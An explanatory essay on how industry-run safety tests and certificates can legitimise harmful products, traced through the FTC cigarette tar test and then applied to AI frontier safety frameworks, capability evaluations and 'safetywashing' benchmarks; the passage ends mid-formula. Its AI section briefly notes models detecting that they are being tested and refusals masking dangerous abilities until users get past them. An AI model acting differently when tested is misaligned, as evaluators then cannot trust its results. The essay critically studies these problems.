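# Industry-led safety testing and certification as legitimation of harmful products

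## What safety tests and certificates are, and why people trust them

In industry-led safety testing and certification, companies test their own products, or choose and pay someone else to test them, and present the results as evidence of safety. This often accompanies industry self-regulation, in which companies or their trade association write and usually enforce the rules. Much ordinary commerce relies on these arrangements. Critics, many of them drawing on the history of tobacco and pharmaceuticals, argue that tests and codes can also serve as legitimation, meaning that they make a product or company seem proper and safe whether or not the evidence supports it. A harmful product may then stay on sale longer, legislatures may see less reason to act, and injured customers may find it harder to win claims. The best-known case is the tar figure for cigarettes, which was measured with a smoking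 machine rather than in smokers.

AI developers now face similar criticism. Those with the most capable models test them for dangerous abilities and publish voluntary commitments about how they will act on the results. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that this work can steer regulators toward voluntary standards that industry controls. Whether this criticism is right in a given case depends on the details of the test, the tester and the certificate, which are easiest to understand in a case where nobody is abusing them.

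### Why buyers need someone else's word

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can judge some qualities before purchase, like the colour of a coat, and others only in use, like the taste of a soup. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after use. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, give the example of a car repair. The driver can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed a new part, and perhaps not whether the mechanic fitted one.

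Safety is often a quality of this kind. Suppose a product raises the lifetime chance of some disease from 1% to 2%. Of a hundred users, two fall ill, perhaps thirty years later. One of them would have fallen ill anyway, and neither can tell whether the product caused their illness. Users can't learn from their own experience that the product doubled the risk, so detecting the harm requires comparing large groups.

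Specialists can miss a harm until many people have used the product. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of medicines, whose unexpected side effects, especially in under-tested groups, are nearly impossible to foresee before release. A US database of adverse-event reports helped reveal inflammation of the heart muscle after Covid-19 vaccination. The finding led to a warning and an adjusted dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

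Buyers can also judge a product by experience, brand or warranty, but *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) finds gaps in each. Experience helps little when people rarely buy something, as with open-heart surgery, or when they cannot trace a failure to its cause. A driver whose brakes wear out early, for example, does not know whether the brakes or the driving caused it. A brand gives the seller a reputation to protect, but it grows out of the seller's own marketing. Warranties are common for cars and televisions but almost unheard of for hospital care, and they tend to cover outright breakdown rather than slow or hidden harm.

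A certifier can fill some of these gaps. It has expertise that the buyer lacks, it can pool the experience of many customers, and it reports results in a form that lets buyers compare sellers. The Chicago Board of Trade began grading wheat in 1848. In 1894 the National Board of Fire Underwriters set up the bureau that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical fittings for a fee and gave makers of good ones a way to distinguish their products. Dranove and Jin write that a certifier's separate identity may make its information seem more trustworthy than advertising, but whether the information deserves more trust depends on the certifier's incentives.

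### From standard to certificate

Specialists call safety testing and certification "conformity assessment", which means showing that a product, process, organisation or person meets specified requirements. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the steps using terms from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

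Safety certification begins with a standard, a document of rules or required characteristics that a recognised body has approved. A performance standard for a water pipe states the pressure the pipe must withstand and how to test it. A design standard specifies the pipe itself, such as copper of a given gauge and diameter. Carnahan and Phelps favour performance standards where possible, because these leave the maker free to find a better pipe.

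Later steps, such as testing and certification, cover only what the standard covers. In their example, a standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but omits its heating element is not enough to give confidence in the pot's electrical safety. A pot could pass every test in that standard at a careful laboratory and still start a kitchen fire.

ISO defines a test as determining one or more characteristics of an object by a specified procedure. A test produces only data, so someone still has to compare the data with the requirement, reach a decision and issue a statement, which ISO calls attestation. Inspections and audits can also inform this decision. Inspectors examine a product or installation, often using a good deal of professional judgement, and their findings generally apply only to the items they saw or the batch those items came from. Auditors work from records and statements of fact.

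In first-party testing, the maker tests its own product. In third-party testing, a body that is neither the maker nor the buyer does it. A laboratory may belong to a manufacturer, an industry association or an unconnected private firm. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission calls for independent third-party testing of children's products, and backs the tests with penalties, market surveillance and a recall system.

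The name of the final statement depends on who makes it. A manufacturer that vouches for its own product issues a supplier's declaration of conformity. Carnahan and Phelps consider this form suitable where a failure would carry little risk, or where there are adequate penalties and ways to get bad products off the market. Certification in the strict sense comes only from a third party, and the rules require the certifier's decision to be impartial and free of commercial or financial pressure. A buyer who reads the certificate cannot observe whether the certifier met this requirement. The primer lists trade associations among the organisations that run third-party certification programmes.

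Some programmes include surveillance, which means repeating checks periodically after the certificate is issued. The US Federal Communications Commission requires private certifiers of radio transmitters to take samples from suppliers or the market, check them, and report every year. In other programmes surveillance is optional, and without it a certificate is based only on the samples the laboratory examined at the start.

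Accreditation bodies sit above certifiers and laboratories, assessing whether they are competent and attesting that they are. These bodies attest to their own compliance with the ISO standard for accreditors, and they evaluate one another. Since 1 January 2026 a single non-profit, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, has run the worldwide arrangement through which they recognise each other's work. It replaced two older organisations, including IAF, whose *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026) names peer evaluation as the continuing basis of confidence. The top of the system therefore relies largely on accreditors vouching for one another. Governments sometimes carry out checks at lower levels. The US workplace safety agency, for example, recognises private testing laboratories and audits them itself.

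The last person in the chain is the reader of the certificate, who may be a shopper, a retailer, an insurer, a regulator or a judge. Carnahan and Phelps advise anyone who uses such results to find out which aspects of the product the assessment covered and which others might affect safety. This is sound advice, but it is hard to follow in a shop. The shopper sees a mark on the base of the coffee pot and would have to go through several documents to learn that the standard covers nothing beyond the cord.

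### Information and acceptance

A certificate has two effects that are easily confused. It provides information, because a certified product may be less likely to do harm than an uncertified one. It also leads people to accept the product. Retailers stock it, inspectors move on to the next one, and buyers stop asking about it. The quality of the information depends on the test, but acceptance depends on what people believe about the test, and those beliefs can be wrong.

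Sociologists who study acceptance call it legitimacy. Most later work has used the definition in *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995), which describes legitimacy as "a generalized perception or assumption" that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" within a socially constructed system of norms and beliefs. The definition does not require the perception to be accurate. Suchman distinguished pragmatic legitimacy, based on the audience's self-interest, from moral legitimacy, based on approval, and cognitive legitimacy, based on being taken for granted. A safety mark can support all three. A retailer wants it for protection against complaints, a parent thinks well of a firm that tests its toys, and after some years hardly anyone can imagine a kettle without one.

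Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, including Suchman, later refined the concept in *Organizational Legitimacy* (2016). They drop the word "desirable", which invites confusion with status and reputation, and distinguish organisations that an audience has judged to be proper from those it simply accepts. For example, state inspectors regularly examine a long-established food company and find it proper, while its customers take it for granted. They add that people often accept an organisation because some influential body has recently validated it. A certificate works in much this way. Other people rely on the certifier's deliberate judgement without examining it, and they tend to lose sight of the limits of its scope.

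Organisations can also win acceptance that does not reflect what they do in practice. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, used the term decoupling for a lasting gap between the rules an organisation displays and what it does. They observe that organisations gain legitimacy and resources by adopting the departments, programmes and procedures that their society regards as rational, whether or not the procedures work. No Smoking signs, for example, help to defend against a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces them. But general rules often fit particular work badly, and close inspection would document the misfit. So the organisation keeps the rules on display and loosens their connection with daily practice. Managers delegate to professionals, state goals vaguely, and let inspection become a formality. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government bodies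 accept credentials at face value, because that makes for a steadier relationship than constant checking.

Meyer and Rowan's article is a theoretical essay that draws many of its illustrations from schools and hospitals and offers propositions for others to test, so it cannot show that any given safety programme is hollow. It does suggest that hollow programmes are more likely where output is hard to appraise, because people then have to rely on confidence in place of performance. Customers and governments can inspect a car and discredit a bad one, Meyer and Rowan observe, which keeps car makers under some discipline. Buyers rely most on certificates for qualities they cannot check, so the demand for certificates is strongest where there is also the most room for decoupling.

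None of this requires anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan describe the confidence that ceremony generates as "in no way fraudulent", and they think it may even be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts. A committee could write a sensible standard for the coffee pot's cord, a laboratory could test the cord well, a certifier could report the result truthfully, and a shopper could still believe that the whole pot was safe. Yew and Judge make a related point about AI. Calling a safety argument a pretext may require evidence about motives, but framing, the selective emphasis of some facts over others, can shape regulation even where the technology gives real protection. Legitimation is likewise a matter of effect. Proof of intent matters a great deal in assigning blame, but a weak test is uninformative even when everyone involved acts in good faith.

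### How little a pass can mean

An invented example shows how widely a certificate's acceptance can differ from the information it provides. In a market of 1,000 products, one in five is harmful. A certifier tests them all, and 95% of the safe products pass. The information in a certificate then depends on how many of the harmful products also pass.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a product is harmful once it has passed:

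P(harmful | pass) = P(harmful) × P(pass | harmful) ÷ P(pass)

In this example, 20% of products are harmful and 95% of safe products pass the test. If the test is lax and 80% of harmful products pass, then harmful products that pass make up 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 of all products, and safe products that pass make up 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. The chance that a certified product is harmful is therefore 0.16 ÷ 0.92, or about 17%, which is only slightly below the 20% chance before the test. If the test is strict and only 10% of harmful products pass, the chance is 0.02 ÷ 0.78, or about 2.6%.

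| | Lax test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful products that pass (of 200) | 160 | 20 |
| Safe products that pass (of 800) | 760 | 760 |
| Certificates issued | 920 | 780 |
| Chance that a certified product is harmful | 17.4% | 2.6% |
| Chance that a failed product is harmful | 50% | 82% |

Both certificates accurately state that the product passed the test. But a reader who assumes the certifier used the strict test when it used the lax one will estimate the risk at 2.6% when it is 17.4%, almost seven times higher. This error comes entirely from the reader's belief about the test, and nothing in the certificate corrects it. The certificate would look the same even if harmful products passed as often as safe ones, in which case a pass would carry no information about whether the product was safe.

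Knowing how many products pass doesn't help much either. The lax test passes 92% of them, but a strict test would also pass about 92% in a market where only 3.5% of products were harmful. The more useful figure is the share of harmful products that pass, and measuring it requires running the test on products whose harm is known from other evidence. For delayed and statistical harms, that evidence may take decades to arrive.

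### What a frontier safety framework contains

The nearest thing to a safety standard in AI is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most date from after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish one. The research organisation METR noted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already done so before the summit. By December 2025, when METR updated its survey, twelve companies had published frameworks.

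Nine of the twelve policies define capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set a threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers run structured tests, called evaluations, to find out whether a model is near a threshold. They typically run them before release, and sometimes also during training and after release.

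A commitment then ties the result to a consequence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the proper form as an if-then rule. If a measure of risk reaches its threshold, the safeguards must reach a matching level, and if they cannot, the developer should pause. At the Seoul summit, according to a UK government press release, the companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight.

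When a developer tests its own model against its own framework and announces that the model is fit for release, the announcement is close to a supplier's declaration, except that the developer also wrote the standard and can rewrite it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) points out that the European Union and California now treat these frameworks as a way to hold developers accountable.

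## How the cigarette tar test misled smokers and regulators

For about forty years, American smokers could compare cigarettes by their tar figures, given in milligrams. Tar is the particulate matter in smoke minus its water and nicotine, and the figure was the amount that a smoking machine collected under fixed puffing conditions. Laboratories followed a detailed procedure to measure it, and for the first twenty years the main laboratory belonged to the US government. But the figure was a poor guide to what smokers inhaled, and it became less accurate as manufacturers redesigned their cigarettes.

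The test grew out of an advertising dispute. In the 1950s cigarette makers measured tar and nicotine in different ways and advertised the results, so buyers could not compare them. Peeler, in *Cigarette Testing and the Federal Trade Commission* (1996), recounts how this "tar derby" ended in 1960, when the companies agreed to drop such claims after talks with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices deceptive advertising. In 1964 the Surgeon General's first report on smoking concluded that it caused lung cancer in men. Two years later the US Public Health Service said the evidence strongly suggested that cigarettes with less tar and nicotine would do less harm. The FTC then reversed its position and allowed companies to advertise yields if they used one standard method and made no claim about reduced health hazards. It also set up its own laboratory.

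### One puff a minute

The FTC chose the Cambridge filter method, which C. L. Ogg, a tobacco chemist at the US Department of Agriculture, had described in 1964. *Review of the Federal Trade Commission Method* (Pillsbury, 1996) describes the procedure. An independent firm bought two packets of each variety in each of 50 places across the country. Laboratory staff picked two cigarettes at random from each packet and kept them for at least a day at 75°F (24°C) and 60% humidity. They then put them in a machine with 20 openings, each with a filter pad to catch the particles.

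The machine drew a two-second puff of 35 mL from each cigarette once a minute. It stopped when the butt was 23 mm long, or 3 mm longer than the filter and its paper overwrap if that came to more. At that mark the cigarette burned through a string, which tripped a switch. Each pad collected the smoke of five cigarettes, one after another. Staff weighed the pad in its holder before and after, measured the water and nicotine on it, and found the tar by subtraction:

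tar per cigarette = (weight gained ÷ 5) − water per cigarette − nicotine per cigarette

The official rating came from 100 cigarettes of each variety, with tar rounded to the nearest milligram.

Ogg told Pillsbury that he had arrived at these settings after watching people smoke on trains, in offices and in meetings, sometimes with a stopwatch. One man lit a cigarette, turned to his newspaper and never took another puff, while another smoked furiously through an argument. Ogg found no average smoker, so he picked values that seemed reasonable. He based the butt length on measurements of butts from hotel and restaurant ashtrays. Researchers at the American Tobacco Company had proposed the same puff in 1936 and said they had chosen it "arbitrarily".

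The FTC stated in 1967 that no two people smoke in the same way, and that the test measured only what a cigarette yielded to a machine under the prescribed method. The test was meant to give smokers who wanted less tar a single standard for comparing brands. In 1978 the FTC explained that a person who smoked a 10 mg cigarette would take in half the tar of a 20 mg cigarette, but only if he smoked both in the same way.

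### Holes in the filter

Manufacturers had several ways to lower a cigarette's tar rating. Filters trapped some of the tar. Faster-burning paper meant the cigarette burned down to the butt mark after fewer of the machine's puffs. Rings of tiny ventilation holes around the filter let in air that diluted the smoke in each puff.

The ventilation holes normally stayed open in the testing machine, but smokers can cover them with their lips and fingers. The FTC's *Cigarette Testing; Request for Public Comment* (1997) cites research suggesting that a significant number of people who smoke ventilated brands block some of the holes some of the time. Many do not know the holes are there, and some holes are too small to see.

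Smokers also puff more intensely than the test machine did. The Surgeon General's 1988 report reviewed 33 studies of puffing, and the middle values were a 43 mL puff every 28 seconds. That comes to about 92 mL of smoke a minute, against the machine's 35 mL. If all smokers had exceeded the machine by the same factor, the test would still have ranked brands correctly. But people who switch to low-yield brands tend to compensate, taking bigger and more frequent puffs than before to get their usual dose of nicotine, so the error was largest for the smokers the ratings were supposed to help.

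The companies closely monitored how the machine handled their filters. In 1977 Lorillard complained that the FTC's machine gripped some cigarettes so deeply that it covered their ventilation holes and raised their ratings. The company asked for a shallower grip. Peeler reports that seven companies commented and that none addressed whether the proposed depth would be closer to how people smoke. The FTC kept the old setting.

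A larger dispute followed over Barclay, a Brown & Williamson brand whose filter had air channels instead of ordinary holes. Barclay received an official rating of 1 mg of tar in 1981. Competitors protested that the channels stayed open in the machine but that smokers' lips crushed or covered them. The FTC agreed that its method did not measure Barclay accurately, revoked the rating and estimated the correct figure at between 3 and 7 mg. When the FTC sued over advertisements that still gave 1 mg, Brown & Williamson replied that the whole rating system was "so flawed that it is itself deceptive", because smokers of every brand compensate. The court accepted that compensation complicated the ratings but ruled against the company because it had not shown that a better method was feasible.

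*The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco* (Winnall, Haynes and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 varieties of cigarette, bought around Melbourne, on a smoking machine under two sets of conditions. The international version of the old method used 35 mL puffs every minute and left the ventilation holes open, while a Canadian protocol used 55 mL puffs every 30 seconds and blocked every hole. Under the old method, more ventilation was associated with less tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide. Under the Canadian protocol that association disappeared, and tar readings were 268% higher overall. Because the experiment changed the puffing and the holes together, it can't show how much of the increase came from each. A machine with every hole blocked also doesn't represent a typical smoker, so researchers have to measure smokers themselves to find out what they take in.

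### One-eleventh of the nicotine

In *Smoking cigarettes of low nicotine yield does not reduce nicotine intake*, Nakazawa, Shigeta and Ozasa (2004) compared the nicotine yield printed on each man's cigarette packet with the level of cotinine in his morning urine, adjusted for how dilute the sample was. The body turns about three-quarters of the nicotine in the blood into cotinine, which lasts much longer than nicotine and passes into the urine. The study covered 458 men who came for health check-ups at a Kyoto hospital in 1998 and 2000.

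The men with the lowest labelled nicotine were 87 smokers of 0.1 mg brands, and those with the highest were 148 smokers whose brands averaged 1.1 mg. If the labels had reflected intake, the first group would have taken in one-eleventh as much nicotine as the second. The second group averaged 1,010 nanograms of cotinine, a breakdown product of nicotine, per milligram of creatinine, a waste product used to correct for dilution. The first group should therefore have averaged about 92, but it averaged 535, nearly six times that.

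The men also answered a standard questionnaire on nicotine dependence. The table below shows each group's cotinine as a percentage of the level in equally dependent smokers of the strongest brands.

| Nicotine on the packet (average) | Expected from the label | All smokers | Low dependence | Moderate dependence | High dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–2.4 mg (1.1 mg) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
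| 0.2–0.8 mg (0.5 mg) | 45% | 76% | 58% | 81% | 92% |
| 0.1 mg | 9% | 53% | 32% | 53% | 85% |

The label meant very little for heavily dependent smokers, because those on the weakest brands had 85% of the cotinine of those on the strongest. The groups smoked almost the same number of cigarettes, between 23 and 25 a day on average, so the weak-brand smokers were getting more nicotine from each cigarette than the machine did. They do not seem to have done this deliberately, since how deeply a man said he inhaled made no difference to his cotinine level.

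The men had chosen their own brands, so the study cannot show what would happen to a particular smoker who switched. It covered only men, most of them probably well off and health-conscious, and it measured cotinine, which tracks nicotine rather than tar. But these limits could hardly account for a gap between 9% and 53%. The results also show that compensation was incomplete, since men who smoked weaker brands took in less nicotine on average, though far more than the packet implied.

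### Who ran the test

The FTC's laboratory opened in 1967. In 1970 the agency proposed a rule requiring tar and nicotine ratings in all cigarette advertising. Five major manufacturers and three small ones then agreed among themselves to print the ratings in certain types of advertisement, and the FTC suspended its rulemaking indefinitely. The agreement did not cover packets. In a 1999 report to Congress, the FTC noted that fewer than 6% of the packets sold in 1997 carried the ratings, and that small manufacturers and importers did not have to test their cigarettes.

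In 1987 the FTC closed its laboratory. According to Peeler, who was on the FTC's staff, it did so mainly because of the cost, but also because it believed it could get the same information elsewhere and check it. The Tobacco Institute Testing Laboratory, which belonged to the cigarette makers' trade association, took over most of the testing. The laboratory sent its results to the companies, which reported them to the FTC under a legal order, and the FTC published them. When the FTC released the 1995 ratings, it explained that makers of generic and less widely available brands tested those cigarettes themselves.

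Pillsbury monitored the industry's laboratory for the FTC, with almost unrestricted access and unannounced visits, and checked its data for consistency from year to year. At a conference in 1994, a scientist asked him whether the companies' reported numbers ever differed from the laboratory's. He would say only that "they are checked". Neither his account nor Peeler's suggests that the laboratory falsified readings. It had no need to, because the same method had produced the same kind of error when the government ran the machines.

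The test method was much harder to change than the laboratory. After the Barclay affair, the FTC asked for comments on compensation. Three health charities described problems with the ratings and called for more research. Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and American Brands replied that compensation was not relevant to the test, and Lorillard said the data were too limited to justify a change. The FTC kept the test as it was, partly because evidence at the time suggested that falling tar levels might have reduced lung cancer deaths.

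The FTC tried again in the 1990s. In 1994 the National Cancer Institute convened experts at the request of the FTC and Congressman Henry Waxman, and they recommended publishing the range of yields that most smokers should expect. In 1997 the FTC proposed testing every brand a second time on the machine, with 55 mL puffs every 30 seconds but with the ventilation holes still open. The four largest manufacturers opposed the proposal. Public health agencies also asked the FTC to wait, because new studies had cast doubt on whether lower-tar cigarettes were less harmful at all. The FTC passed the question to the Department of Health and Human Services in 1998 and repeatedly asked Congress to give cigarette testing to an agency with more scientific expertise.

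In 2008, fourteen years after the experts recommended changing the test, the FTC voted 4-0 to withdraw its 1966 guidance. It said that statements of yields measured by the Cambridge method were "confusing at best" and likely to mislead people who expected proportionately less tar from lower-rated brands. Advertisers could no longer suggest that the FTC endorsed the test.

### The industry's part in the ISO standard

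European countries and many others used a nearly identical method from ISO. Much of the technical work came from CORESTA, a research association founded in 1955 whose members are mainly tobacco companies. In a 1993 letter, a research employee of Philip Morris Europe described CORESTA as "100% controlled by the industry" and ISO's tobacco committee as about 80% industry. He wrote that the best course was to do the technical work in CORESTA and have ISO endorse it.

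In *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, written in 2001, Baker (2014) disputes the charge that the industry invented the test for its own ends. He points out that the FTC specified the first standard in 1966 and that CORESTA published its version three years later. He is right about the order of events, although the standard puff originated with American Tobacco's researchers. But his account gives CORESTA a central role in the international standard. Differences between national methods had shifted tar readings by about 10%, and ISO settled on a common method in 1991 after CORESTA had compared results between laboratories.

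A change in test method can decide whether a cigarette meets a legal limit. When the European Community capped tar at 15 mg, Marlboro measured about 15.5 mg. Under the new ISO method it measured about 14.5 mg, and a Philip Morris executive reminded a colleague in a 1993 memo that "no product change ever took place".

Industry scientists still help write such standards. Tobacco Reporter's *Apples to apples* (2019) describes how ISO developed its first standard for e-cigarettes. CORESTA proposed it and supplied the draft method, and a principal scientist at British American Tobacco led the project. Manufacturers know the equipment, and their involvement does not make a method wrong, but it gives them an early say in what the method leaves out.

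### Less tar, but not less disease

The rating system was a success by its own measure. The sales-weighted average tar rating of cigarettes in the United States fell 44%, from 21.6 mg in 1968 to 12.0 mg about thirty years later. Cigarettes rated at 15 mg or less grew from 2% of the market to more than 83%.

If those ratings had reflected what people inhaled, smokers should have become healthier. The 1994 expert committee found that lower-yield cigarettes had only a small effect on cancer risk and none on heart disease. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute reported that the risk of death among continuing smokers had risen since the 1950s. It suggested that later smokers might have had more lifetime exposure to smoke, or that low tar might bring less benefit than people had believed. Other researchers linked changes in puffing and cigarette design to a rise in a cancer that develops deeper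 in the lung. However, two British papers from 1995 suggested that lower tar might reduce some risks.

A 2001 National Cancer Institute review found "no convincing evidence" that changes in cigarette design had brought an important decrease in the disease caused by smoking, according to testimony in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Accuracy of the FTC Tar and Nicotine Cigarette Rating System* (2012), the record of a 2007 hearing. The review also found that the FTC's figures did not help smokers estimate the tar in a given cigarette or compare brands. After more than thirty years, nobody could demonstrate the health benefit that had justified the test, although this does not prove that every low-yield cigarette was as harmful as every strong one.

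### What the companies knew

The companies' private knowledge came out in the US government's civil racketeering case against them, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006). Judge Gladys Kessler of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against the companies. In a passage quoted by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, she found that they had falsely promoted low-tar and "light" cigarettes as less harmful "in order to keep people smoking and sustain corporate revenues", despite what they knew internally. She also found that they still would not admit serious health effects they had recognised internally decades earlier, CNNMoney (2006) reported.

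An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009. It affirmed liability for every defendant except the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research, which had both disbanded, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States, et al. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*. Kessler had ordered the companies to publish corrective statements, which ran in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018 after years of appeals, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

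Compensation was publicly known by then. Brown & Williamson had argued in open court in 1983 that it affected every brand, and the FTC recognised the problem by the mid-1980s. Kessler's finding concerned the companies' marketing. They kept selling low-tar cigarettes to people worried about their health, many of whom took "light" to mean safer. The companies had reason to know that the machine's figure did not support that belief.

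### "Not intended to reflect actual smoker intake"

Lorillard (2008) gave the industry's reply when it opposed the withdrawal of the FTC's guidance. It argued that the machine was never meant to predict what a smoker takes in, as the FTC had said since 1967, and that the government had chosen the method, published the results and policed the advertising. Lorillard added that the FTC had cited no consumer research showing that smokers misread the figures, and that nobody had found a better test. If some smokers were confused, it argued, a line in the advertisement could explain that the yield depends on how intensely a person smokes.

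Much of this defence is true. The FTC did adopt the test, and federal officials did encourage smokers to switch to lower-tar cigarettes. But the defence assumes that the tar figure is a fair comparison between brands, and compensation undermines that comparison too. The test ranks cigarettes smoked identically, so it is little help to people who smoke them differently because of the feature that lowered the rating.

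Companies sometimes presented the machine's tar ratings as a measure of what smokers took in. American Tobacco advertised that ten packs of Carlton, rated at 1 mg of tar per cigarette, would give a smoker less tar than one pack of certain other brands. The FTC charged that this claim misused the ratings, and the company settled in 1995.

The record is mixed on whether a better test existed. In 1998 the four largest manufacturers argued that the FTC's proposed second run would replace one set of "(arbitrary)" ratings with another and leave the brands in the same order. They also cited nicotine tests in Massachusetts, where blocking some of the ventilation holes had barely changed the ranking. Winnall and colleagues blocked all of them and found that ventilation no longer predicted the yield. In 2018 ISO issued standards for an "intense" regime, which combines the puffs that the FTC had proposed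 in 1997 with fully blocked holes. *Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products* describes this regime alongside the older one. The machine's settings are still fixed, so it cannot reproduce compensation. The industry was right that no such test could predict an individual's intake, but that is at least as good a reason to stop advertising the number as to keep it.

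Baker argues that compensation is only partial in the short term, so smokers who switch to low-tar brands do take in less smoke. The Kyoto figures partly support this, because average nicotine intake fell as the labelled yield fell, but the reduction could be small for the most dependent smokers. The 2001 review found no convincing evidence that lower yields had brought an important fall in disease.

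The government's role explains why people trusted the figure, but it did not make the figure more accurate. In 2002 Japan's health ministry published tests of seven popular brands under conditions closer to human smoking, and these found higher tar and nicotine yields than the FTC method did. Two days later, according to Nakazawa and colleagues, Japan Tobacco ran newspaper advertisements telling smokers that the FTC method was officially approved throughout the world and that the nicotine yield on the packet was valid for them.

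## Whether AI safety tests measure the danger

A developer cannot let people try to make a biological weapon to find out whether an AI model would help them. It has to test a safer substitute, much as cigarette testers used a smoking machine in place of a smoker, and the results are useful only to the extent that the substitute resembles the real danger. AI developers can rewrite their tests every few months, which the FTC never did with its cigarette tests. But AI testing is also harder in one respect, because a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested.

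### From hazard to release

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developed with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The checklist roughly follows the order of an evaluation, and a dangerous model could go undetected at any stage.

The developer first chooses a hazard and describes how a model might contribute to it. A dangerous model can pass at this stage because nobody looks for the danger it poses. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frontier safety frameworks against risk-management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Their frameworks tend to start from a fixed list of hazards, such as weapons and cyberattacks. The scores cover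 only written commitments, so a company may do more in practice.

Many of the tasks in AI safety tests are benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. A human uplift study measures the danger more directly, because it compares people who have the model's help with people who have only ordinary tools such as a web search. A model that does poorly on exam questions might still be a useful laboratory tutor, and only the uplift study would reveal it. Small changes to the tasks also matter. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. This may well have improved the test, but harder questions also lower a model's score, and a reader who did not know about the change could mistake the lower score for a lack of ability.

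The developer then has to draw out the model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation. A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task, or that the testers did not give it enough time, tools or instruction. The effect can be large even on elementary questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) put such questions in groups of four and counted how often a model got every question in a group right on every try. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash did this for 8.0% of groups without step-by-step reasoning and 44.7% with a high level of it. Safeguards can also hide ability. A model that has learned to refuse questions about pathogens will score badly on a test of pathogen knowledge, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that it may look less dangerous than it would be once users found a way past the refusals.

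The fourth step is to compare the score with a capability threshold. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. Without advance registration, a developer can see the score before deciding what it means. All twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They often described their thresholds with words such as "severe" without giving a measurable condition.

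Finally, someone decides whether to release the model, often with a launch date approaching. The checklist covers how long staff had to interpret the results before release, whether they disagreed about them, and which exact version was tested, since a company may keep adjusting a model after the tests. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" even for pausing development, and several let companies judge risk relative to what competitors have released. A company could therefore still sell a model that crossed a threshold.

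Developers describe this science as immature. Yew and Judge quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in 2024 called its "nascency" a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early. It is also a reason to be cautious when a developer claims that its model has passed safety tests.

### Safety scores that track general ability

A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for this problem in the safety benchmarks of the time. Safetywashing means presenting work as an advance in safety when it is not one. The researchers were concerned that a developer could train a larger model, get higher safety scores, and announce progress on safety when the model had only become more capable.

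The researchers collected 26 chat models' scores on twelve tests of general ability, including mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varied most between models. This sum captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. For each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, they then calculated the correlation between the models' capability and safety rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they are opposite.

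| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Calibration error | Stating confidence that matches accuracy | 0.20 |
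| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite attempts to get round the refusal | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking hazardous biological knowledge | −0.88 |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Ren and colleagues also found that Google DeepMind had reported one part of a bias benchmark as a safety measure, although the benchmark's designers had included that part as an ordinary question-answering test for comparison.

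The choice of formula alone can turn a safety measure into a measure of ability. One common way to score a model's stated confidence is the Brier score, where lower is better. It has two parts:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

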